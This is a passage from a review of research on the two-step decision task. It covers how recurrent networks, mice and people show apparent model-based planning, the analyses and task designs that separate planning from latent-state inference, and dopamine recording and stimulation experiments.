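Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the LSTM and Bayesian agents had the same internal structure. They trained a separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian ones worked well. The reverse translation was less accurate, which they attribute to the LSTM's tendency to use several states where the Bayesian agent has one.

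Their results also show that decoding a belief from a network's activity does not establish that the network itself uses the belief. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks could often predict the Bayesian states about as well as the states of trained networks could. A large random network tends to give each history its own pattern of activity, and a flexible enough decoder can calculate the belief from that pattern. The preference-change plot avoids this problem because it measures how the network responds to each new outcome.

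### When the Bayesian account fails

The theory describes the best solution to the training problem, but training may not find it. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds it "very strong". *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states the same two conditions for near-Bayesian behavior, which are that the network can represent the solution and that training fully converges.

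What the network computes also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that an agent trained to maximize average reward is indifferent to risk and treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. The paper changes the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. People are often sensitive to both, so a network trained on average reward may be a poor model of human choice even when it has learned its task perfectly.

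In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) found tasks in which reward training alone was not enough. They compared ordinary meta-RL networks with networks whose recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward. In these predictive networks, only the part that chose actions was trained to maximize reward. The two designs had the same layers, except for the components that made the predictions.

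The networks trained only on reward and those trained on prediction both came close to the best possible reward on ordinary bandits and on bandits with changing reward probabilities. On these tasks, the reward-only networks still had less compact internal states, which matched the Bayesian beliefs less well. They fell behind in reward on harder tasks, including a version of the Tiger problem. In this problem, an agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. It can give up a little reward to listen for an unreliable clue, and the tiger sometimes moves. When the clues were least reliable, only the networks trained on prediction approached the best possible reward.

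The other task was a close variant of the eleven-armed bandit that Wang and colleagues' network had solved. The reward-only networks learned to try the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently, whereas the networks trained on prediction did. The different results on similar tasks suggest that success depends on details of the set-up as well as on whether a good solution exists.

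The two-step task makes few of these demands. An outcome in state a is as informative about the latent state as an outcome in state b, so the learner can choose the action that currently looks better without giving up information. This makes the task a favorable case for the Bayesian account, and the results of Ji-An and colleagues may not carry over to tasks that require deliberate exploration.

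The comparison by Kuo and colleagues also shows that learning to predict is another way to acquire a belief about a latent state. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* uses this idea to model the two-step task, with a recurrent network that learns by predicting observations and a separate reinforcement learner that chooses the actions.

### What fixed transitions leave open

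The preference-change plot distinguishes ways of updating, but it cannot show whether a network uses the transition probabilities when it chooses. Every model-based learner that Ji-An and colleagues compared with the network updated its values by a fraction of the prediction error. A planner can instead use a belief p about the latent state, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson's reference planner did. Its preference is then proportional to 2p − 1, as in the Bayesian model, so the two can produce the same plot. The result is therefore good evidence that the network tracks something close to p, and evidence against ordinary value learning, but it does not rule out planning with that belief.

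The network did not need to plan during training, though, because a fixed rule mapping beliefs to actions was always correct. Such a rule is a simpler explanation of the network's behavior than planning, but only changing the transitions could distinguish the two explanations.

Training on changing transition probabilities would remove the simplest shortcuts. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reverses these probabilities in an animal experiment for this purpose. After a reversal, a reward in state a favors the action that used to lead mainly to state b, so a fixed rule that maps the rewarded state to an action fails.

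A more elaborate form of latent-state inference could still succeed. Suppose a network also tracks q, the probability that the transitions are currently in their original arrangement. A is the correct choice if a is better and the transitions are original, or if b is better and they are reversed. The probability that A is correct, minus the probability that B is, works out as:

(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

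If a planner averages over the same two uncertainties, the difference between its action values is a fixed multiple of this quantity, so the two would again have the same preferences. Because there are only two arrangements, a network could learn the right response to each combination of beliefs during training. The networks of Moskovitz and colleagues had an even easier version of the task, because a cue signaled each change.

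More varied training makes it harder for a network to store a response for every case. Duan and colleagues trained their networks in varied, random environments, but the reward the networks earned does not show what procedure they used to earn it.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the procedure itself in a related setting. They trained a transformer on navigation tasks in which it received a record of someone else's exploration of a new environment and had to give the best action from a given position. In one set of tasks, the environment was always a five-by-five grid, but the location of the reward and the appearance of each position changed. In another, the environments were branching mazes whose layout also varied.

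In new grids, the transformer often went straight to the reward after a single example of finding it. It also took shortcuts in more than 60 percent of tests where the record contained only a roundabout path, compared with 2 percent for a random policy. Fang and Rajan analyzed the transformer's internal computations and found that it calculated intermediate results as it processed the record, stored them with its memories, and retrieved them when it had to choose. This process matches neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning, although the transformer's behavior would usually count as a sign of planning.

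This procedure does part of the planning before the choice arises, somewhat as a successor representation does. It suggests that training on varied tasks can produce flexible behavior without searching possible futures at the moment of choice. However, Fang and Rajan trained the transformer by showing it the correct actions, so their result does not establish which procedure a recurrent network would learn from reward alone.

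## Task designs and analyses that separate planning from its imitations

Choices can distinguish two strategies only if the strategies sometimes lead to different choices. Researchers look for such differences by analyzing choices over many trials, or by changing the task or what the subject knows about it so that a strategy that used to produce the same choices as planning no longer does.

### Lagged regression

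A lagged regression rules out the reward-as-cue strategy, which depends only on the previous trial. It does not rule out latent-state inference or a successor representation, because the influence of earlier trials fades gradually under both, as it does under planning.

### Fitting models to choices

Model fitting compares the strategies more directly. The researcher writes each candidate strategy as a set of equations, finds the parameter values that make the subject's choices most probable, and compares how well the candidates predict those choices. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, this method could tell a planner from a latent-state learner, but the candidates always included the strategy that had produced the choices.

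In a model comparison, some model will fit best even if the true strategy is not among the candidates. Suppose a rat uses latent-state inference, and the researcher compares only model-free, model-based and hybrid learners. The model-based learner, or a hybrid with a model-based weight near 1, will probably fit best because its choices come closest to the rat's, and the researcher will conclude that the rat plans. More data will make this wrong conclusion look more certain, because the model-based learner's advantage over the model-free one grows with the number of trials.

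The winning model can also describe the subject poorly. Feher da Silva and Hare reported an example on a 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, which shares its title with their later essay. They fitted the usual hybrid model to people's choices, simulated new choices from the fitted model, and ran a regression on both sets with four earlier trials as predictors. The real and simulated patterns differed substantially.

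Researchers can also estimate whether a better model exists without knowing what it is. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, trained recurrent networks to predict what a subject would choose next. Such a network can approximate many strategies, so it should predict the subject better than the researcher's model does if that model is wrong, but have little or no advantage if the subject is merely inconsistent.

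Ger and his co-authors tested the idea on 300 simulated agents in the two-step task, 100 for each of three strategies. They imagined laboratories that each had a model of only one strategy. Each laboratory compared its model with the network to judge whether an agent followed the known strategy or an unknown one. These judgments were about 86 percent accurate, but accuracy fell to about 70 percent when a logistic regression replaced the network.

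Ger and colleagues then studied 54 people who had each played three sessions. The hybrid model predicted the choices of people with low IQ scores less accurately than those of people with high scores. Results from the networks suggested that the low scorers chose less consistently, and that the hybrid model missed no more of the pattern in their choices than in other people's.

This method can indicate that a strategy is missing from the researcher's list, but it is poorly suited to detecting a latent-state learner that the researcher has modeled as a planner. Detection would require the network to predict choices noticeably better than the planning model does, which is difficult because the two strategies lead to very similar choices.

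### Reversing the transitions

Another approach is to change the task so that the imitating strategies fail. Suppose action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, and the transitions then swap, so that A leads to a on only 20 percent of trials. A latent-state learner whose fixed rule is to choose A when a is better will keep following it. The table compares this learner with a planner that has learned about the swap. Both know which state is better, and the better state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2.

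| Better state | Transitions | Fixed rule: choice and chance of reward | Planner: choice and chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Original | A, 0.68 | A, 0.68 |
| b | Original | B, 0.68 | B, 0.68 |
| a | Swapped | A, 0.32 | B, 0.68 |
| b | Swapped | B, 0.32 | A, 0.68 |

If both arrangements are equally common, the fixed rule wins on half of all trials, no better than chance. Reward-as-cue also fails, because a reward in *a* no longer favors the same action in every block.

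An ordinary model-free learner can still adapt to a swap. When A is no longer rewarded, the learner gradually shifts to B without representing why the rewards changed. Reversals exclude fixed rules, but researchers still need other evidence to separate planning from model-free learning. Reversals also don't rule out the more elaborate latent-state learner of the previous section, which infers the current arrangement of the transitions as well as the better state.

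### Mice with changing and fixed transitions

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and six co-authors (2021) used transition reversals with mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A mouse first poked its nose into either a top or a bottom port. A port on the left or right then lit up, and a poke there sometimes delivered water. Each first choice led to one side port on 80 percent of trials (the common transition) and to the other on the rest. The two side ports gave water with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, in either order, or 0.4 each. The reward probabilities, the transitions or both could change between blocks, which lasted about 64 trials on average.

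The main data came from 17 mice and 230,237 trials, all from day 22 of training onward. In blocks where one action was better, the mice chose it 68 percent of the time by the end of the block. They adjusted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than when the rewards reversed (22.7 trials).

The usual mark of planning changes in this task. When a planner has to keep learning the transitions, a common transition is itself a reason to repeat the choice. Suppose a planner values a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, and estimates that A leads to a with probability 0.8, which makes A worth 0.68. It moves this estimate a fifth of the way toward each new observation. After the planner chooses A, and before it takes the reward into account, a common transition raises the estimate to 0.84 and the value of A to about 0.70. A rare transition lowers them to 0.64 and about 0.58.

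Akam and Rodrigues-Vaz simulated both kinds of learner with parameters fitted to the mice. The planner showed large effects of reward and of transition, and a smaller interaction between them. The model-free learner showed a large effect of reward and little else. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) had already examined the general problem of how changes in the task alter the stay probabilities expected from each strategy.

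The mice matched neither simulation. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward and after a common transition, but reward and transition on the last trial showed no significant interaction (P = 0.79). The transition effect was closer to the planner's, while the lack of an interaction was closer to the model-free learner's. In the lagged regression, an interaction appeared for earlier trials, strongest two trials back, which the researchers had not expected.

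The best-fitting model combined model-based and model-free control with features that models of this task usually lack: forgetting of the values and transitions of actions the mouse had not taken, a tendency to repeat choices over several trials, and values for particular movements, such as going from the left port to the top one. These features greatly improved the fit. The evidence that mice use both kinds of control therefore comes from a model comparison and depends on which features the researchers included.

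Mice adapted much faster to reward reversals when the transitions were fixed. They showed no overall effect of reward on the next choice but a strong interaction between reward and transition type, which is the textbook pattern for a planner. Ji-An and colleagues later reanalyzed the fixed-transition data, which cover ten mice and 133,974 trials.

Akam and Rodrigues-Vaz suggest three possible explanations:

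- **More planning.** Mice may plan in both versions but rely on planning more when the transitions are fixed. The size of the difference is hard to explain this way, because a planner can handle changed rewards and changed transitions about equally well.
- **Latent-state inference.** With fixed transitions, mice may infer which side currently pays more and follow a habit for each case.
- **A successor representation.** Stored predictions about future states also allow quick adjustment when only the rewards change.

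The experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct. But the version of the task that permits fixed habits produced the purer "model-based" pattern, so if the transitions have never changed, a strong interaction in a heavily trained animal is weak evidence of planning. The same applies to Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks, which trained for a million trials with fixed transitions.

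The researchers also write that a successor representation could not solve the changing version. But in a task this short, a learner that uses one stores the same transition probabilities as a planner, so reversals rule it out only if it updates those probabilities too slowly.

### Recording and silencing the anterior cingulate cortex

Transition reversals also make recordings of brain activity easier to interpret. With fixed transitions, a mouse that chooses the top port always has reason to expect the same side port, so activity related to the choice looks the same as activity related to the expected state. After a reversal, the same choice predicts the other side port, so the two kinds of activity can be distinguished.

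Akam and Rodrigues-Vaz imaged calcium activity in 2,385 neurons from four mice in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that earlier work had linked to monitoring the outcomes of actions. Around the time of the choice, activity reflected which side the chosen port currently led to. Once a side port lit up, activity reflected whether the transition had been common or rare. Both findings come from a smaller set of 589 neurons in three mice, because few imaging sessions covered both arrangements of the transitions.

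Activity related to reward depended strongly on where the reward arrived, and neurons that distinguished reward from non-reward tended to do so for only one side. The researchers also defined ten points in a trial by the mouse's choice, the second-stage state and the outcome. They used the activity of 1,053 neurons to identify which point a mouse had reached, and were right 95 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

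A fixed rule that maps the rewarded side to an action does not require predicting the next state, so these recordings are evidence that the mice had information a planner would need. To test whether the mice used it, the researchers silenced the region with light in 11 mice on a randomly chosen one in six trials. The light stayed on from the outcome of one trial until the choice on the next. Twelve control mice received the same light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it.

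Silencing the region reduced the influence of the last transition on the next choice (P = 0.007) but did not change the influence of reward or of the interaction between the two. The reduction was larger in mice with a higher model-based weight in the fitted model (r = −0.91). In a simpler reversal task, where planning and model-free learning recommend similar choices, silencing the region had only a very subtle effect.

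The results are good evidence that mice used recent transitions to choose and that this region helped them do so, but weaker evidence of which calculation the mice used. The light covered the whole period from outcome to choice, so it could have disrupted either the updating of the transition estimates or their use. It would also affect a learner that uses transitions to infer the current arrangement and then follows a stored response.

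### What people know about the task

Experimenters can explain the transitions to people but not to mice. A planner can use the explanation immediately, whereas reinforcement takes many reversals to build a habit.

Castro-Rodrigues and Akam tested how explaining the task affected the 57 healthy volunteers who still showed no reliable model-based control after three uninstructed sessions. They explained the task to 41 volunteers and gave the other 16 no explanation. In the fourth session, 21 of the 41 used model-based control, compared with 1 of the 16. The interaction coefficient rose by 1.07 in the group that heard the explanation, 0.93 more than in the other group.

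Behavior changed within a single session of 300 trials, so slow reinforcement of a new habit probably didn't cause the change. But a person could derive a rule from the explanation, such as pressing "up" after a coin on the left, and then follow it without thinking ahead on each trial. The experiment therefore separates people who know the structure from people who don't, without showing whether those who know it plan on every trial or plan once and remember the result.

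The experimenters also checked whether the uninstructed volunteers had played too fast to plan. They gave 20 more people a slower version with forced delays. Only 3 of them showed reliable model-based control by the third session.

Knowledge of the task can also explain differences between groups. The study included 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which researchers had previously linked to weaker model-based control. Over the three uninstructed sessions, their interaction coefficient barely changed (−0.04), while healthy volunteers' rose by 0.39. After the explanation, model-based control increased similarly in both groups. A weak interaction may therefore mean that people have not worked out the task, even if they can plan once they understand it.

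The researchers gave 42 other healthy volunteers a version in which the transitions reversed. It was too complex for most of them, and explaining it did not reliably lead to model-based control, although a few people learned the structure. This version best excludes fixed rules, but it is difficult to use with people in a single day, whereas mice learned theirs over three weeks.

Reaction times are a weaker test of planning. The volunteers' reaction times differed between common and rare transitions before they used the transitions to choose, although the difference grew after they heard the explanation. Akam and Rodrigues-Vaz point out that a subject may just be preparing the movement that usually comes next. The original human task reduces this problem by varying which movement selects each second-stage option.

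### Planners with a mistaken model

Subjects who infer latent states can look like planners even when they do not plan, while planners with a mistaken model of the task can look partly model-free.

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Hare and Feher da Silva describe an earlier experiment in which participants unexpectedly showed negative effects of reward, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. The researchers concluded that people had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions.

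In the new study, 45 people played either a "magic carpet" or a "spaceship" version, with the same probabilities as the original task. The 2018 poster compares their model-based weights with those from two earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Median weight | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, 17 people | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues, 206 people, original task | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
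| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The interaction coefficient was 5.9 times as large in each story version as in the data from Kool and colleagues. These are separate experiments, so differences in participants or procedures may explain part of the gap.

The researchers also simulated planners with false beliefs. One type had a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. A person might learn this way if they thought outcomes after rare transitions were less useful for predicting future outcomes. The next table applies these rates to the worked trial from the opening section, with 80/20 transitions, starting values of 0.5 and β = 5.

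| What followed the choice of A | Ordinary planner's chance of staying | Mistaken planner's chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.68 | 0.57 |

If common and rare transitions are weighted equally, the ordinary planner's stay probability averages 0.50 whether or not the previous trial was rewarded. The mistaken planner's averages 0.60 after a reward and 0.40 after no reward. A regression on the mistaken planner's choices would therefore show a reward effect as well as an interaction, which could be misread as a mixture of strategies even though this planner has no model-free component.

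Another type of simulated planner treated one first-stage symbol as unlucky and halved the value of the options that followed it. Feher da Silva and Hare's poster reports that both the regression and the hybrid model wrongly identified both types of planner as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning. Model fitting failed because none of the candidate models matched the strategy that had produced the choices.

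In the spaceship version, different first-stage displays could have the same meaning, which allowed a further test. A simple model-free learner credits the particular display it responded to, so a reward should influence its next choice less when the next trial shows a different display. In people, reward had a similar effect across displays with the same meaning. This favors the explanation that people used a mistaken model of the task over simple model-free learning, although a model-free learner that recognized the displays as equivalent could produce the same result.

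It is still unclear whether good instructions remove the model-free pattern entirely. Other researchers repeated the magic carpet experiment with 59 people and again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior. Excluding participants who misunderstood the instructions made little difference. Fuller instructions seem to increase model-based choice, but misunderstanding may not explain all of the remaining reward effect.

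### Small networks fitted to choices

Each classical model in these comparisons encodes a strategy that a researcher thought of in advance. Ji-An and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by training very small recurrent networks, many with one to four units, to predict the choices of individual animals and people. Unlike the reward-trained networks in the previous section, these learned only to match a subject's choices.

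The researchers compared small recurrent networks with more than 30 classical models, including versions of model-free learning, model-based learning and Bayesian inference. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a typical classical model, so it could appear to predict behavior better just by fitting noise. They therefore scored every model on trials not used to fit it.

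The networks predicted choices best in every animal data set. Two units were enough for rats in the two-step task with fixed transitions, and four for mice in the version with reversals. The networks also did better than any classical model that carried the same number of variables from trial to trial. The improvement was consistent, though sometimes modest, which suggests that the many plausible classical models did not include the animals' true strategy.

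The researchers also fitted networks to simulated learners whose strategies they knew. The best network predicted about as well as the true model and needed the same number of variables. This makes it less likely that the networks' success with animals came from flexibility alone.

Networks this small are also easier to interpret. For several rats and mice, the preference-change plots showed a pattern that none of the classical models produced. When an animal chose A, made a rare transition to b and received a reward there, its preference moved toward indifference. A planner's preference would move toward B, and a simple model-free learner's toward A. Ji-An and colleagues call this pattern reward-induced indifference. It was weaker in the task with changing transitions, and animals that showed it more strongly tended to perform better (ρ = 0.62).

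The stay-probability plot would hide this pattern, because a group's stay probability could also be near one half if some animals reliably stayed and others reliably switched. The new plot shows how one animal's preference changes from its previous level, but not why the animal becomes indifferent.

In a simple reversal task without a second stage, the plot for one monkey looked more like a model-free learner's than a Bayesian learner's. An unrewarded choice weakened the monkey's current preference but did not count as a reward for the other option. In the two-step task with fixed transitions, however, such a plot cannot show whether an animal that tracks the latent state also plans.

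The main drawback is the amount of data the networks need. They required between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models, but people in these experiments usually play only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on many subjects, then trained a small network to match the teacher's predicted probabilities for one subject. For a representative mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

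With this method, they analyzed 1,961 people who had played the original two-step task. Across this and two other human tasks, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best, which suggests that people's choices depend on more variables than the animals' did. In the two-step task, the value of a rewarded action drifted toward a level that depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Adding patterns found in the networks to the classical models improved those models' predictions.

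### Automated model discovery

A small network still has to be translated into a strategy that people can understand. Some researchers now use language models to write candidate strategies directly as short computer programs. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, describe a system of this kind called DisCo. It works in a repeated cycle:

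1. A language model receives a description of the task and some of the best programs so far, and writes new ones.
2. A validator rejects programs that cheat, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict. To detect programs that use later trials, it corrupts the future data and checks that the current prediction stays the same.
3. The system fits each remaining program to the first half of a person's trials and scores its predictions on the second half, with a penalty for extra parameters.
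4. From time to time, the language model simplifies programs whose parameters duplicate one another or hardly vary between people.

The two-step data came from 548 people who each played 200 trials in the study by Gillan and colleagues. The researchers kept a fifth of the participants for the final test. They ran the search five times from each starting point, with 200 candidate programs per run. The scores use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better.

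| Model | Average BIC |
|---|---|
| Model-free baseline | 257.9 |
| Hybrid baseline | 255.2 |
| DisCo, starting from a null model | 240.5 |
| DisCo, starting from the model-free baseline | 221.2 |
| DisCo, starting from the hybrid baseline | 221.3 |

Adding planning to the model-free baseline improved the score by less than 3 points. A search improved on the hybrid by about 15 points when it started from the null model, and by about 34 when it started from either the hybrid or the model-free baseline, which has no planning component. Much of what makes people's choices predictable in this task may therefore have little to do with the balance between model-free and model-based control. However, the baselines were simplified versions of the models by Daw and colleagues, so fuller versions might close part of the gap.

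Kwon and colleagues also found that without the validator, the search tended to produce programs that broke the task's constraints and had less consistent links to independent measures of cognition. A good predictive score did not guarantee a plausible account of how people choose. The validator can check that a program uses only information available at the time of the choice, but not whether a person made the same calculation. In the original task, where the transitions never change, a program that plans and one that uses stored predictions could get the same score.

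## What recordings and interventions in the brain show

Recordings can show what information the brain holds before a choice, and interventions can test whether a particular signal affects the choice. Much of this work on the two-step task concerns dopamine, because dopamine activity resembles the reward prediction error.

### The dopamine-prefrontal hypothesis

The activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex reflects recent choices, rewards and values, so the brain seems to contain two complete systems for learning from reward. One changes synapses under the influence of dopamine, and the other works through prefrontal activity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose that dopamine builds the second system by slowly training the prefrontal network until its activity can produce model-based choices, as happened in their simulations.

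The hypothesis makes two predictions for the two-step task:

- **Dopamine during training.** Disturbing brief dopamine signals while an animal first learns the task should interfere with the development of model-based control.
- **Prefrontal input to dopamine.** Dopamine signals reflect the structure of the task because the prefrontal network supplies the value estimates behind them. Silencing the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, should therefore eliminate model-based dopamine signals.

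The mouse experiment described next tested neither prediction, because the researchers manipulated dopamine only in trained animals and did not silence the prefrontal cortex. The earlier experiment that silenced the anterior cingulate cortex measured the effect on choices, not on dopamine.

Experiments on other tasks provide indirect evidence. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) found that mice needed synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex to get better at a reversal task over many sessions, but not to adjust their choices within a session once they were experts. *Expectancy related changes in the firing of dopamine neurons* (2024) reports that, in rats, expectancy-related changes in dopamine firing depend on the hippocampus. That result resembles the second prediction but concerns a different brain region.

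### What mice infer from a reward

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained mice for four to six weeks on a version of the reduced task. A mouse poked its nose into a left or right port, and then either an upper or a lower port lit up. Each first choice led to one of these second ports on 80 percent of trials, and this mapping stayed fixed for each mouse. In most blocks, one second port gave water with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, while in neutral blocks both probabilities were 0.5. A mouse could therefore treat the reward probabilities as a single latent state and infer it from where water arrived.

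The main data came from 18 mice and 181,323 trials. A reward made the mice more likely to repeat their first choice after a common transition and more likely to switch after a rare one. This interaction between reward and transition was strong (coefficient 0.507), and rewards influenced choices for several trials. After an unrewarded trial, however, the mice were about as likely to repeat their choice following a rare transition as following a common one.

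Neither an ordinary model-based learner nor an ordinary latent-state learner behaves this way, because both learn as much from a missing reward as from a reward. The researchers therefore gave the model-based learner separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors, and let it gradually forget the value of a port it had not visited. They made the latent-state learner distinguish a reward in the upper port from one in the lower port but treat all missing rewards as the same event, so a missing reward gave it little information about which port was better.

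Both modified models closely reproduced the stay probabilities. Neither model fitted the choices clearly better than the other, and fitting a mixture of the two did not clearly favor either one. Even more than 180,000 trials of choices were not enough to distinguish model-based learning from latent-state inference.

The two models differ in how a reward at one port affects the value of the other port. The table uses the numbers from the worked examples in earlier sections, where both states start with a value of 0.5 and a reward arrives in state b.

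| Learner | Value of b after the reward | Value of a after the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, with a separate value for each state | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Latent-state inference | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Only the latent-state learner lowers its estimate for a without visiting it. If dopamine reflects prediction errors based on these estimates, the mouse's dopamine response on arriving at a should be smaller when the previous trial ended in a reward at b. The model-based learner in the table would not produce this effect.

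Blanco-Pozo and colleagues measured calcium activity in the dopamine neurons of 12 mice and dopamine release in six others. They recorded from the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons, and from two parts of the striatum that receive dopamine.

A reward on the previous trial increased the dopamine response when the mouse reached the same port again and, as latent-state inference predicts, decreased it when the mouse reached the other port. In a further analysis, the responses reflected the outcomes of several earlier trials. Rewards had a much stronger effect than missing rewards on both the dopamine responses and the mice's choices.

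The timing of the signal also supports the idea that dopamine encodes a prediction error. In the formula from the opening section, the value of a state is added when the animal enters it and subtracted when the animal leaves it for the outcome. A high-value port should therefore increase dopamine when it lights up and reduce the dopamine response to the reward that follows. This reversal was clearest in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Dopamine also varied with the recent rate of reward and the direction of the mouse's movements, so the signal contained more than a prediction error.

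These recordings are good evidence that the mice treated the two reward probabilities as linked. They count against a model-based learner that keeps separate values, but a planner that tracks the latent state, like the reference planner of Wang and Kurth-Nelson, would also lower the value of *a* after a reward in *b*. With fixed transitions, the dopamine signal cannot distinguish such a planner from a learner with a stored rule.

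### Stimulating and inhibiting dopamine neurons

In new groups of mice, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested whether dopamine caused the effect of a reward on the next choice. They used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice on a quarter of trials. The light came just after the first choice in some sessions and with the tone that announced the outcome in others. Five control mice lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the light to activate the neurons.

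Stimulation after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial (P = 0.008). Natural dopamine responses were largest at the outcome, but stimulation then had no significant effect on whether the mice next repeated their first choice (P = 0.168) or chose the action that usually led to the port where they had received stimulation (P = 0.723).

The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.048, meaning the results were about 21 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome in another seven mice did not change the next choice either, with a Bayes factor of 0.062, or about 16 to 1 in favor of no effect.

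A weak manipulation is unlikely to explain this result. In a separate test, the mice repeatedly poked a port to receive the same stimulation, and in a simpler task, inhibition made other choices less likely. Stimulation at the outcome also made the mice start the next trial sooner.

The result counts against two simple accounts of how trained mice use rewards. If dopamine credited the final reward directly to the first choice, stimulation at the outcome should have made the mice repeat that choice. If dopamine updated the value of the second-stage port for use in planning, stimulation should have favored whichever action usually led to that port. The mice did neither, so the information that changed their next choice probably reached the brain's decision circuits by another route. The experiment does not show whether dopamine was needed while the mice were learning the task.

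In one version of the dopamine-prefrontal hypothesis, Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that dopamine might both train the prefrontal network and inform it about recent rewards. They used this idea to simulate an experiment in which Stopper and colleagues changed rats' preferences between two levers by blocking or stimulating dopamine. Changing the prediction error that the simulated network received as input had a comparable effect, even though the network's weights were frozen.

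Dopamine stimulation at the outcome did not change the mice's next choice in the two-step task, which counts against dopamine as the main source of reward information in that task. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also say that the network could learn about rewards from the senses, such as the taste of juice. The mice had such cues, since they heard different sounds for reward and non-reward and then tasted the water. The result does not count against dopamine's proposed role in slow training.

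### A network trained by prediction and reward

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a network to show how dopamine could resemble a prediction error without causing the trial-by-trial changes in choice. It has two parts:

1. A recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex. At each step it receives the current observation and the last action, and training adjusts its weights so that it better predicts the next observation.
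2. A network without recurrence represents the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. It receives the current observation and the activity of the recurrent "cortex". Actor-critic training, driven by reward prediction errors, teaches it to estimate value and choose actions.

To predict whether a port will give water, the recurrent part has to retain information about where earlier rewards occurred. Its activity therefore came to track the latent state, even at the first choice, when the next observation depends only on the action and the fixed transition probabilities. The "basal ganglia" then learned which action to take for each pattern of activity.

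With its weights frozen, the network showed the transition-outcome interaction without planning. Its recurrent part predicted the next observation only after the network had selected an action, and those predictions served only to train the recurrent weights, not to compare actions.

The original network learned equally from rewards and missing rewards, unlike the mice. In a modified version, the recurrent part received zeros instead of its observation whenever no reward arrived, so it had no information about which state had gone unrewarded. This version's stay probabilities matched the pattern in the mice. A reward in one state also raised that state's value and lowered the other's, as in the dopamine recordings.

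The network reproduced the effects of stimulation too. The researchers assumed that stimulating dopamine changes the weights in the "basal ganglia" as a positive prediction error would, strengthening the action just taken in the situation where it was taken. Stimulation after a left choice therefore makes another left choice more likely on the next trial. Stimulation at the outcome, after a poke in the lit upper port, strengthens poking that port when it is lit, which does not affect the next choice between left and right. A real reward still influences that choice because it changes the activity of the recurrent "cortex".

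The network trained by Wang and Kurth-Nelson arrived at the same stay pattern by a different kind of training:

| | Wang and Kurth-Nelson | Blanco-Pozo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the recurrent part | Reward prediction errors | Errors in predicting observations |
| Training of action choice | Reward prediction errors | Reward prediction errors |
| What changes between test trials | Activity in the recurrent network | Activity in the recurrent "cortex" |
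| Stay probabilities | Transition-outcome interaction | Transition-outcome interaction |

The stay-probability plot therefore cannot show whether a recurrent network learned to track the latent state because doing so earned reward or because it improved prediction.

Testing the two predictions of the dopamine-prefrontal hypothesis would not easily distinguish these accounts either. In both models, action choice depends on reward training, so disturbing dopamine during training should impair model-based choices. Both also estimate value from recurrent activity, so silencing the prefrontal cortex should remove the inferred values from the dopamine signal. Recording prefrontal activity in animals trained with disturbed dopamine would be more informative. This activity might still track the better port despite the animal's poor choices if the cortex learns by prediction, but should track it poorly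 if the cortex learns only through dopamine.

### Prediction errors in the human striatum

To study prediction errors in people, researchers usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Daw and colleagues used it during the original two-step task to test whether the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, carried purely model-free prediction errors. They expected it would, but the signal there reflected the same mixture of model-free and model-based predictions as people's choices. This result challenged the idea that the brain has a separate model-free learner with its own error signal.

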